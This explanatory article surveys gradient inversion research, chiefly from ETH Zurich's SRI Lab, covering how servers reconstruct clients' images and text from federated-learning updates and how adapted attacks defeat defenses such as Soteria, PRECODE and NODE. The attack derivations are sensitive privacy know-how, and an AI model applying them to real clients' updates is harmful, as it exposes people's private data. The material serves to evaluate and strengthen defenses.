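# Gradient leakage research at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab: reconstructing private data in federated learning

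## Federated learning and how a gradient can reveal data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants. Each participant, or client (a phone, a bank, a hospital), computes an update to the model from its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the clients' updates into the next version of the model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and developers have since applied it to phone keyboards, speech recognition and medical research. Gradient leakage, also called gradient inversion, is the reconstruction of a client's private data from its update. Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) at ETH Zurich has published such attacks on images, text and tables since 2021.

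Federated learning is meant to protect privacy by keeping raw data on the client. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, added that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. This is true, but an update can contain far less information than a client's whole photo library and still contain one complete photo. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues give an example of leakage in which a model takes word counts as its input, and the nonzero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

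The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (November 2024) that federated learning can help an organisation use less personal information, but that the shared updates may indirectly expose the training data. It told organisations to assess what an attacker could learn by observing gradients, following the model over time or seeing a single client's update, and to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies if they find a risk.

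The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, examined the question in more detail in their *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (June 2025). They say that one breach is very unlikely to expose everything, because there is no central store of personal data, but that nobody should assume the exchanged updates are anonymous. They call reconstruction complicated, expect it to work for only a fraction of the training data, and think that in most cases it may not be possible, so the organisation responsible has to assess each system separately. The document describes a technology and does not state EDPS policy. Whether they are right about most cases depends on the protocol, the model and the number of examples behind each update.

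### One round of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters $w$ to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. The protocol determines what the clients send back.

Under FedSGD, client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over a single batch of its data and sends that. The server weights each gradient by the client's number of examples $n_k$, out of $n$ in total, and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$:

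$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Under FedAvg, the client takes many such steps and then sends the resulting parameters, which the server averages with those from other clients. A client with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and passes over its data 20 times takes 240 steps before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues preferred FedAvg because it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. FedAvg also changes what an attacker can see. A FedSGD server receives the gradient itself, while a FedAvg server sees only the client's starting and final parameters. The difference between them gives the sum of gradients computed at intermediate models that the server never saw.

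The attacker in most of this research is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but may store and analyse each client's update separately. A malicious server is a stronger attacker because it alters the model or its parameters to make reconstruction easier.

Differential privacy and secure aggregation both limit what such a server learns, but they hide different things. Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $S$ of outputs,

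$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether that person's data was used. Training usually achieves this by clipping each gradient to a maximum length and adding Gaussian noise. Together, these steps hide the individual's contribution but preserve patterns that many people share. They protect a client from the server only if the noise is added before the server sees the update. Noise that the server adds later protects people from those who see the finished model.

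Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed it for federated learning in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Usually, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the total. The server cannot identify each client's contribution, but the cryptography does not limit what the sum reveals.

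### Recovering one example exactly

For one kind of layer, recovering a single input takes nothing more than a division. In a linear (or fully connected) layer, neuron $i$ multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w_i$ and adds a bias $b_i$, giving $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

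The weight gradient is the input times some number, and the bias gradient is that number. A server that receives both can divide:

$$x = \frac{\partial L / \partial w_i}{\partial L / \partial b_i}$$

Suppose a neuron's weight gradient is (0.12, 0.27) and its bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact input, (0.4, 0.9). This works whenever the bias gradient is not zero, and a layer usually has hundreds of neurons to choose from.

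Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that gradients can leak data in this way to an honest-but-curious server. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the result to networks made up entirely of fully connected layers, where the attacker can work back layer by layer to the original input. Most image classifiers, however, begin with convolutional layers. In these networks, the division at a later linear layer recovers only that layer's input, which is a processed version of the image.

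Inputs are harder to recover from a batch. If a second example, (0.8, 0.1), has a bias gradient of 0.1 at the same neuron, its weight gradient is (0.08, 0.01). The totals are now (0.20, 0.28) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.5, 0.7), which is neither input. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them gives the same result because it halves both totals. The result is a mixture of three parts of the first example to one part of the second, in proportion to their bias gradients. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) states the general rule that the gradient of a fully connected layer is a linear combination of its inputs. Another neuron gives another mixture of the same two examples, but the server knows neither the examples nor the proportions.

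Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero and pass back no gradient when $z_i$ is negative. If only one example in the batch activates a given neuron, that neuron's gradient comes from that example alone, and the division is exact again. Attacks that invert gradients by formula have lately become much better at large batches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from one FedSGD round, with an attacker who only observed an honestly trained network. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the model's parameters. For plain FedSGD, at least, the European authorities' "in most cases may not be possible" now looks too optimistic.

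### Gradient matching

Where no formula applies, the attacker can search. The server knows the model, so it can compute the gradient that any invented input would have produced, and it can adjust that input until its gradient agrees with the one the client sent. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, wrote this as an optimization problem. Given the client's gradient $g$, find the dummy input $x'$ and label $y'$ that minimize the squared distance

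$$\left\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \right\rVert^2$$

The attack starts from random noise. In each iteration, it computes the dummy gradient and its distance from the real one, then adjusts the pixels and the label to shrink that distance. It runs for up to 1,200 iterations per image, and the model's parameters stay fixed. On four image datasets, the reconstructed images were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. The same method recovered most of the words in three sentences from a language model's gradients.

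The conditions favored the attacker. Because the search needs second derivatives, Zhu and colleagues replaced the network's ReLU units with smooth sigmoid ones and removed its strides (the steps by which a convolution skips over pixels). They used untrained, randomly initialized networks. Batches slowed the search badly. They attributed this to the number of equivalent answers, since a batch of eight images has 40,320 possible orderings, all with the same gradient. Updating one image at a time helped, but the attack stopped working above a batch size of 8 or a resolution of 64×64 pixels. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-reviewer called the paper borderline and doubted that the attack was plausible for batched gradients.

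Enough noise stopped this first attack, but it also made the model much less accurate. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the model reached 76.3% accuracy without noise. Gaussian noise of variance 0.001 reduced accuracy to 73.3%, and the images still leaked. Variance 0.01 prevented the leak but reduced accuracy to 45.3%.

A few months later, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that the label can be read directly from the gradient, leaving only the input to search for. With the standard cross-entropy loss and a single example, the gradient at the output layer is negative for the true class and positive for every other class, so its sign reveals the label.

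Geiping and colleagues then took the label as known and changed how the attack compares gradients. A gradient's length, they argued, mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries the information about the example's content. So they dropped the squared distance in favour of cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between two gradients, and minimized

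$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x', y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y) \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The last term is a prior, which represents what the attacker knows about likely data before seeing the gradient. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the term favours smooth images over noisy ones, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. They also replaced the second-order method L-BFGS with Adam, the optimizer most people use to train networks.

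The older attack still did far better on the small, smooth, untrained network its inventors designed it for, scoring 46 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original; higher is better) against the new attack's 18. On a trained ResNet, a standard image network, the older attack scored 6.9 and the new one about 14, enough for recognizable pictures. A separate test on a trained ResNet changed one component of the new attack at a time. The full version scored 20.1 decibels. Replacing cosine similarity with squared distance lowered the score to 15.1, and replacing Adam with L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1. Removing the image prior lowered it only to 20.0, so the prior contributed almost nothing in that test.

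Geiping and colleagues also tested the settings that people had expected to protect clients. When they reconstructed 100 CIFAR-100 images from their averaged gradient, most of the results were unrecognizable, but a few clearly showed their objects. A client has no obvious way to know which of its images will be exposed. Taking multiple local steps under FedAvg also gave little protection. With eight images in one batch, the reconstructions were as good after five passes over the data as after one. However, these FedAvg tests used an untrained network and assumed that the server knew how many steps the client had taken.

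Researchers still use both attacks as baselines, but they are no longer a fair measure of the threat. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists later developments: generative models as priors, larger batches, attacks that pool several rounds, and attacks on text. Gradient matching remains in use because it requires little of the attacker. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) rates it the most practical family of attacks despite its "unsatisfactory performance", because generative attacks depend on too many conditions and clients can easily detect analytic ones. The objection to analytic attacks has since weakened, because the passive attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changes nothing in the model that a client could detect.

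### The SRI Lab's attacks as tests

The lab's series begins with *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), which derived the theoretically optimal attack and treated both baselines as approximations of it. *LAMP* applied gradient matching to text, *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* addressed clients that train for many steps, and *TabLeak* addressed tabular data. In 2024 the lab moved from approximate to exact recovery of whole batches, with *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) for networks with ReLU layers and *DAGER* (2024) for language models.

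Dimitar Dimitrov, a co-author since the first paper, explains the rationale for the series in his ETH thesis, *Testing Federated Learning Privacy Through Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025). He argues that earlier attacks were so limited in scope that they made the danger look smaller than it was. He treats an attack as a test that sets an upper bound on how well federated learning can protect data. If an honest-but-curious server can recover the data in some setting, the protocol protects it no better than the attack shows. A failed attack doesn't show that the data is safe, because a better attack may exist. For example, the 2019 attack stopped working at a batch size of 8, but within a year it was clear that this was a limit of that attack rather than a property of federated learning.

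## The Bayesian framework and its tests of three defenses

A better attack may always exist, so it helps to know what the best one would do. Balunović and colleagues worked this out in the first paper in the lab's series, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. They then attacked three recent defenses and recovered nearly perfect images from all of them, at least early in training.

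In this framework, the attacker knows two probability distributions. The prior $p(x)$ gives the probability of each input. The conditional distribution $p(g \mid x)$ describes the defense by giving the probability that a client holding $x$ sends the gradient $g$. An undefended client always sends the true gradient, while a client that adds Gaussian noise sends values scattered around it. Balunović and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense because they do not want to count secrecy about the method as protection.

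### The best possible attacker

An attacker is a function $f$ that turns a gradient $g$ into a guess $f(g)$. The guess fails if it lies more than a distance $\delta$ from the true input, and the attacker's risk is the probability of failure:

$$R(f) = P\big[\lVert x - f(g) \rVert > \delta\big]$$

Once $g$ has arrived, the probability of each possible input is $p(x \mid g)$. A guess succeeds if the true input lies in the ball $B$ of radius $\delta$ around it, so the risk is one minus the probability inside that ball, averaged over gradients:

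$$R(f) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_g \int_{B(f(g),\,\delta)} p(x \mid g)\, dx$$

The attacker can choose a separate guess for every $g$. The lowest risk therefore comes from always choosing the center of the ball that holds the most probability. Bayes' rule says that $p(x \mid g) = p(g \mid x)\,p(x)/p(g)$, and $p(g)$ is the same for every guess, so it drops out:

$$f(g) = \arg\max_{x_0} \int_{B(x_0,\,\delta)} p(g \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

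This is the Bayes-optimal attacker. Nobody with the same knowledge can achieve a lower risk.

Suppose, for example, that a gradient is a single number and that only two inputs are possible. Input A has gradient 1.0 and input B has gradient 2.0. The client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the server receives 1.6. An attack that only measures distance picks B. But suppose A is also four times as common as B, with a prior of 0.8 against 0.2. Leaving out a constant that both share, the log scores are

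$$A:\; -\frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} + \ln 0.8 \approx -0.94 \qquad\quad B:\; -\frac{0.4^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} + \ln 0.2 \approx -1.93$$

The best attacker picks A and is correct about 73% of the time. If the noise were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the scores would be −4.72 and −3.61, and the attacker would pick B, because a more precise gradient outweighs the prior. This may be why removing the image prior barely weakened Geiping and colleagues' attack on undefended gradients.

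### From the formula to a working attack

A small CIFAR-10 color image consists of 3,072 numbers, and integrating over a ball in that many dimensions is intractable. Balunović and colleagues replace the integral with something easier. Dividing it by the ball's volume $V$ turns it into an average, and Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

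$$\log \frac{1}{V}\int_B p(g \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx \;\ge\; \frac{1}{V}\int_B \big[\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)\big]\,dx$$

The attack maximizes the right-hand side. It starts from a random image, samples $k$ points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ uniformly from the ball around it, and averages their scores:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\log p(g \mid x_i) + \beta \log p(x_i)\big]$$

The attack then moves the image in the direction that raises this average, and repeats. Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so the attack uses total variation in place of $\log p(x)$, with the weight $\beta$ to compensate for the poor fit.

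The result is an approximation and is no longer optimal. An average of logarithms drops sharply if the ball contains even a few very improbable points, which hardly affect the original integral, so different images can maximize the two. The main experiments also use only one sample per step ($k = 1$), although a separate test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed that more samples speed up the search. If the approximate attack fails against a defense, that is much weaker evidence that the defense works than a failure of the exact Bayes-optimal attacker, which would establish it for inputs and noise of that kind.

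### What earlier attacks assume

With a single sample at the center of the ball, the older attacks turn out to be special cases. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\log p(g \mid x) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert g - \nabla_w L(x, y)\rVert^2$$

If every image is also equally likely, maximizing the score means minimizing the squared distance between gradients, which is what the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues does. Geiping and colleagues' attack combines a total-variation prior with a noise model in which only the angle between gradients matters. That model is a valid probability distribution only if gradients have a limited size, for instance because the client clips them. With Laplacian noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise, the distance to minimize is the sum of absolute differences. The choice of distance measure is therefore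 an implicit assumption about how the client altered the gradient.

Balunović and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess about the defense weakens an attack. They attacked gradients computed from single images, 100 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network before training and after 500 training steps. The defenses added Gaussian or Laplacian noise of scale 0.1 to the gradient, either alone or after setting a random half of its entries to zero. They tuned each attack over about 500 combinations of settings.

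They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE) between the original image and the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

At 20 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of its range. Every 10 decibels more means a tenfold smaller squared error. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the untrained network:

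| Defense | Bayes | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 |
| Laplacian noise | 21.87 | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 |
| Pruning + Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 16.60 | 16.20 | 18.73 |
| Pruning + Laplacian noise | 20.54 | 16.25 | 16.13 | 17.40 |

The attacks handle pruned entries differently. If the client sets an entry with a true value of 1.0 to zero, the server might receive 0.02 after noise. The squared-distance attack treats 0.02 as a measurement of the true value and gives the correct image a penalty of about 48 for this entry alone. The Bayes attack allows for a 50% chance that the client set the entry to zero, so its penalty is about 0.7. Across both datasets and both training stages, the Bayes attack beat the next-best attack by 1.7 to 3.1 decibels whenever the client pruned.

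The Bayes attack has no such advantage under plain noise. With Gaussian noise, the Bayes and squared-distance attacks are the same up to a constant, yet after 500 steps on CIFAR-10 they scored 17.94 and 18.64 decibels, so differences of 0.7 decibels can come from tuning alone. Balunović and colleagues write that the Bayes attack wins in every case except plain Gaussian noise, but in their results the absolute-distance attack is level or slightly ahead in all four comparisons under Laplacian noise. This fits the theory better than a Bayes win in every comparison would have, because the absolute-distance attack already assumes Laplacian noise and so should be hard to beat.

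A synthetic test supports the same conclusion. The inputs were 20 random numbers with a known Gaussian distribution, and the defense added Laplacian noise. The attack based on the correct assumptions, Gaussian inputs and Laplacian noise, came significantly closer to the true input than attacks based on the other three combinations of Gaussian and Laplacian assumptions. For real images, the prior can still be improved. Adding only the information that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 raised the squared-distance attack's score on MNIST by 0.1 to 0.5 decibels.

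### Soteria, ATS and PRECODE

All three defenses appeared in 2021, and their designers had tested them against existing attacks. Balunović and colleagues attacked each one on CIFAR-10, with one image per gradient.

Soteria, which Sun and colleagues designed, alters the gradient of a single layer. It searches for a small change to that layer's input that would distort the reconstructed image as much as possible, and computes the layer's gradient from the changed input. The client still sends the true gradients of all other layers, so the attack ignores the altered layer and matches the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which layer was altered can try each in turn. The attack worked even when Soteria protected the largest layer, which held roughly 80% of the network's weights. As a shortcut, Balunović and colleagues applied Soteria only when they attacked, not while the network trained.

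ATS (Automatic Transformation Search), by Gao and colleagues, modifies the images rather than the gradient. It searches for sequences of roughly three to six image transformations that preserve accuracy while making a trained network's gradients hard to invert. Balunović and colleagues ran an existing attack, published by Geiping and colleagues in 2020, from the first training step and recovered large parts of the images despite the heavy transformations. The reconstructions were good for the first 10 to 20 steps, but after 50 steps the attack no longer worked reliably. Gao and colleagues had scored their transformations on trained networks, but the gradients of a randomly initialized network reveal its input whatever the transformation.

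*PRECODE* (2021), by Daniel Scheliga, Patrick Mäder and Marco Seeland, proposed a defense that adds randomness inside the network. Its module compresses an image's internal representation into a probability distribution, draws a random sample from it, and computes the prediction from that sample. Scheliga and colleagues argued that the gradient therefore "does not contain direct information on the input sample". In a fully connected network it still does, because the module sits just before the last layer and the first layer multiplies the raw image by its weights. The random sample changes how strongly each first-layer neuron affects the loss, but this factor cancels when the attacker divides the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, leaving the image itself. The reconstructions had a PSNR above 150 decibels in every experiment, so they were exact up to rounding error. Balunović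 and colleagues tested only a fully connected network, and wrote their own version of PRECODE because no public code existed.

In *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022), PRECODE's designers conceded that more sophisticated attacks could defeat it and proposed adding noise to the layers in front of the module. In *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023) traced the weakness to the module's position. The module randomizes only its own gradients and those of later layers, so an attacker can ignore them and reconstruct the image from the earlier ones, in convolutional networks too. Ignoring the defended gradients also defeated Soteria. The module would have to sit near the input to prevent this, but there the original design reduces accuracy too much and adds too many parameters, so Scheliga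 and colleagues proposed a convolutional replacement.

None of these three attacks depends on the Bayesian derivation. One ignores a layer, one uses an existing method earlier in training, and one is a division known since 2017. Balunović and colleagues show that each fits their formula with a suitable choice of $p(g \mid x)$, but the formula is more useful for examining which inputs remain plausible under any defense, given exactly how that defense changes the gradient.

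### Testing a defense throughout training

Balunović and colleagues' first lesson for anyone proposing a defense is to test it throughout training, because networks leak most at the start. In their noise experiments on CIFAR-10, the Bayes attack's PSNR was 2 to 4 decibels higher at step 0 than at step 500. One likely reason is that gradients shrink as a model learns, so noise of a fixed size hides less at the beginning. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* describes how fixed noise also overwhelms the small gradients late in training and reduces accuracy. For ATS, the dangerous period is short, but clients that the server picks in the first rounds get little protection.

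The second lesson is to test against an attacker who knows the defense, ideally the Bayes-optimal one and otherwise a well-tuned approximation. Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, measured how much this matters. They ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on MNIST against five defenses, first unchanged and then with a small adaptation to each. The scores are in decibels:

| Defense | Unchanged attack | Adapted attack | Adaptation |
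|---|---|---|---|
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 | Search for the random sample together with the image |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 | Prune the dummy gradient in the same places |
| Pruning of small entries | 12.9 | 36.1 | Same |
| Pruning of small and large entries | 9.7 | 35.6 | Same |
| CENSOR | 8.2 | 16.4 | Wait until the defense switches off |

PRECODE looked like the strongest defense against the unchanged attack but was the weakest against the adapted one. The adaptations require little inside knowledge. For example, pruning leaves zeros in the gradient, so the server can see which entries are missing. CENSOR, which replaces gradients with random ones orthogonal to them, runs only in the first few epochs, and keeping it on throughout training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14%. It covers the most vulnerable period but still leaks afterwards, so testing it only at the start or only at the end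 would be misleading.

Luo and colleagues criticize the Bayesian paper for basing its theory on specific network architectures. The criticism applies to the PRECODE attack, which needs a fully connected first layer, but not to the derivation of the optimal attacker, which holds for any network. Their own defense sends a compressed approximation of each layer's gradient, and their tests of it meet half of the standard. They tested it against an attacker who trains a second network to undo the compression, using data similar to the client's, but they ran their attacks only in the first round of training.

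### Defenses from 2026

Three defenses from 2026, a small sample of the year's proposals, do not meet the standard either. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise to the 10% of convolutional channels that matter most to the prediction, and only to the fine-grained, high-frequency part of their weights. They tested two existing attacks on 10 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the reconstruction quality of the stronger attack, which uses a generative model as its prior, from 20.4 to 11.2 decibels. They cite Balunović and colleagues but did not test the obvious adapted attack. An attacker could try to ignore the noisy channels, as with Soteria, and use the 90% that carry no added noise.

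Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, give each client a second network, a hypernetwork, that generates most of the weights of its image classifier from a private list of 128 numbers. The client sends only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps the list and the final classification layer. In a test on 50 images with Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack, PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.2 to 8.3. Withholding information is a more promising approach than scrambling one layer. Guo and colleagues argue that an adapted attack is infeasible because the server cannot compute a matching gradient without the private parts, but they didn't test one. An attacker could search for the 128 numbers and the final layer together with the image, much as Luo and colleagues searched for PRECODE's random sample.

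The third defense, NODE, comes from *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. The client adds noise at a right angle to its gradient, scaled so that the cosine similarity between the true and the sent gradient stays at a chosen value, such as 0.1. NODE was tested more broadly than the other two defenses, against five existing attacks on several datasets. Against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, structural similarity (a score on which 1 means an identical image) fell from 0.99 to 0.08, while the model's accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.3%. None of the five attacks used knowledge of NODE, and the results do not separate early from late training.

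The Bayesian framework suggests an attack on NODE. An attacker who knows the fixed angle can rule out any image whose gradient does not form exactly that angle with the one the client sent. The fixed angle also undermines a theorem in the NODE paper, which states that the method has the same differential-privacy budget as ordinary noisy training. Under NODE, two datasets with different gradients have almost no possible outputs in common, so the differential-privacy bound cannot hold. An attacker could check a guess at the client's data by measuring the angle and the length.

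Research on model inversion, which reconstructs typical training data from a trained model, has the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defenses had seemed to work because researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings, and that simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more from the defended models.

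Ordinary random noise has been a stronger defense, because an attacker who knows the method still cannot recover the information it removes. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks image models that clients fine-tune through a small set of added parameters. It found that strong noise greatly reduces what even its improved attack recovers. The amount of noise needed depends on the size of the gradients. In the experiments of Balunović and colleagues, attacks on untrained networks still recovered images at almost 22 decibels when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

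## Recovering text: LAMP and DAGER

Phone keyboards were among the first uses of federated learning, but text is harder than images to recover by gradient matching. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one in a table of vectors called embeddings. An attacker can adjust an embedding gradually, like a pixel, but almost none of the vectors along the way match a token, so the attacker must eventually replace each vector with the nearest one in the table. If an embedding is slightly too far off, this step picks the wrong token, whereas a similar error in a pixel hardly affects the image.

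Word order is the other obstacle. The model adds a position vector to each embedding, but the position often has little effect on the gradient, so the right words in the wrong order can match the client's gradient almost as well as the original sentence. Gradient descent moves in small steps and has trouble swapping two words. The 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues therefore found many of the right words but few of them in sequence. So did TAG, a 2021 refinement by Deng and colleagues that adds absolute differences to the distance between gradients.

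### How LAMP works

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, alternated between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the words. Their attack draws 500 random sets of embeddings, keeps the one with the best-matching gradient, and tries 500 reorderings of it. It then runs 75 steps of gradient matching, using either cosine distance or TAG's combined distance. During this search the embeddings tended to grow longer and longer, probably because a transformer's attention layers respond mostly to direction. The attack therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average length of the $n$ reconstructed embeddings $x_i$ close to that of the $V$ embeddings $e_j$ in the vocabulary:

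$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\lVert e_j\rVert\right)^2$$

Next come 200 random rearrangements. Each one swaps two words, moves one word, moves a run of words, or moves the start of the sentence to the end. The attack scores each candidate by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\log P(t_{l+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_l)$$

The first term is the gradient error plus the length penalty. The second is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are according to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack adopts the best candidate if it scores lower than the current sentence, and then returns to gradient matching.

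Suppose gradient matching produces "nice weather is." when the client's sentence was "weather is nice." Moving "nice" after "is" leaves the gradient error about the same but makes the sentence far more probable according to GPT-2, so the attack accepts the move.

### What LAMP recovered

The main target was BERT, a Google language model, which the clients were training to sort sentences into two classes. Balunović and colleagues attacked 100 random sentences from each of three datasets: CoLA (example sentences from linguistics books, typically 5 to 9 words), SST-2 (movie reviews of 3 to 13 words) and Rotten Tomatoes (movie reviews of 14 to 27 words). The attacker knew each sentence's label and length. A real attacker could try every combination of the two, since there were only two classes and the sentences were short, but this would take more computation.

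They scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures of how much two texts overlap. ROUGE-1 scores matches between single words, and ROUGE-2 scores matches between pairs of neighbouring words, both from 0 to 100. "Nice weather is" scores 100 on ROUGE-1 against "weather is nice", but 50 on ROUGE-2, because only one of its two word pairs matches. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

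The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, using LAMP's cosine variant for single sentences and its other variant for batches of four:

| Dataset and batch size | TAG, words | TAG, pairs | LAMP, words | LAMP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 1 | 78.9 | 10.2 | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| SST-2, 1 | 75.6 | 18.9 | 88.8 | 56.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 1 | 60.3 | 3.5 | 64.7 | 16.3 |
| CoLA, 4 | 56.2 | 6.7 | 66.2 | 21.8 |
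| SST-2, 4 | 61.0 | 12.3 | 69.5 | 32.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 4 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 35.1 | 4.2 |

LAMP's main advantage is in recovering word order. This advantage is modest on longer reviews, and with four of them in a batch, LAMP recovers almost no pairs of adjacent words. But a low score for word pairs can still mean a serious leak. LAMP reconstructed one review's phrase "lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship" as "lovely depiction mysteries of mysteries of friendship", which makes it easy to guess what the client wrote.

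The language model accounts for much of the gain. Without it, LAMP's pair score on CoLA falls from 51.9 to 26.6, slightly below the 29.6 it reaches with no rearranging. This effect is much larger than that of the image prior in Geiping and colleagues' attack. The Bayesian framework suggests that this is because the choice between two word orders depends on the prior when the gradient barely distinguishes them. The prior can also lead to the wrong choice. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *FEDSPY-LLM* that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are about equally fluent.

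Further training gave little protection against the cosine variant, which still scored 85.8 for words and 46.2 for word pairs after two passes over the CoLA data. The other variant fell to 40.3 and 9.3. Local training didn't help much either. When a client took four training steps, each on one sentence, before sending its parameters, LAMP scored 66.5 and 21.0, about the same as for a single batch of four. Fine-tuning uses such small learning rates that the model hardly changes between steps.

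Balunović and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the gradients and measured its effect on the model's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the model's score from 0.557 to 0.364. The better LAMP variant still scored 69.6 for words and 29.4 for pairs. The cosine variant, which was stronger on undefended single sentences, dropped to 27.7 and 2.0, so testing it alone would have made the noise look effective. Stronger noise might stop both variants, but they did not try it because the model had already lost so much quality. They also did not clip the gradients, so this was not a test of differential privacy.

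### From approximate to exact recovery

LAMP gets worse with every sentence added to the batch. The lab's later attacks avoid this, up to a limit, by using the structure of the gradient instead of searching for a match. If the columns of $X$ are the $b$ inputs to a linear layer, and $Z$ holds the layer's outputs, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\, X^{\top}$$

Each row is one neuron's mixture of the same $b$ inputs, so the matrix has rank at most $b$, meaning that at most $b$ of its rows are linearly independent. With a layer of 2,000 neurons and a batch of 20, the server receives 2,000 mixtures that all lie in a 20-dimensional space. If the batch is smaller than the layer, that space normally contains every input exactly.

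For images, knowing the space is not enough, because any blend of two photos also lies in it. *SPEAR*, by Dimitrov and colleagues, separates the images using the zeros that ReLU neurons produce. A single image leaves about half of the neurons inactive, so about half of its neuron gradients are zero, while a blend of many images has hardly any zeros. The attack picks $b-1$ neurons at random and solves for the combination of mixtures that is zero at all of them. If an image left all of those neurons inactive, the solution isolates that image, and the attack recognizes it by the many zeros at the other neurons.

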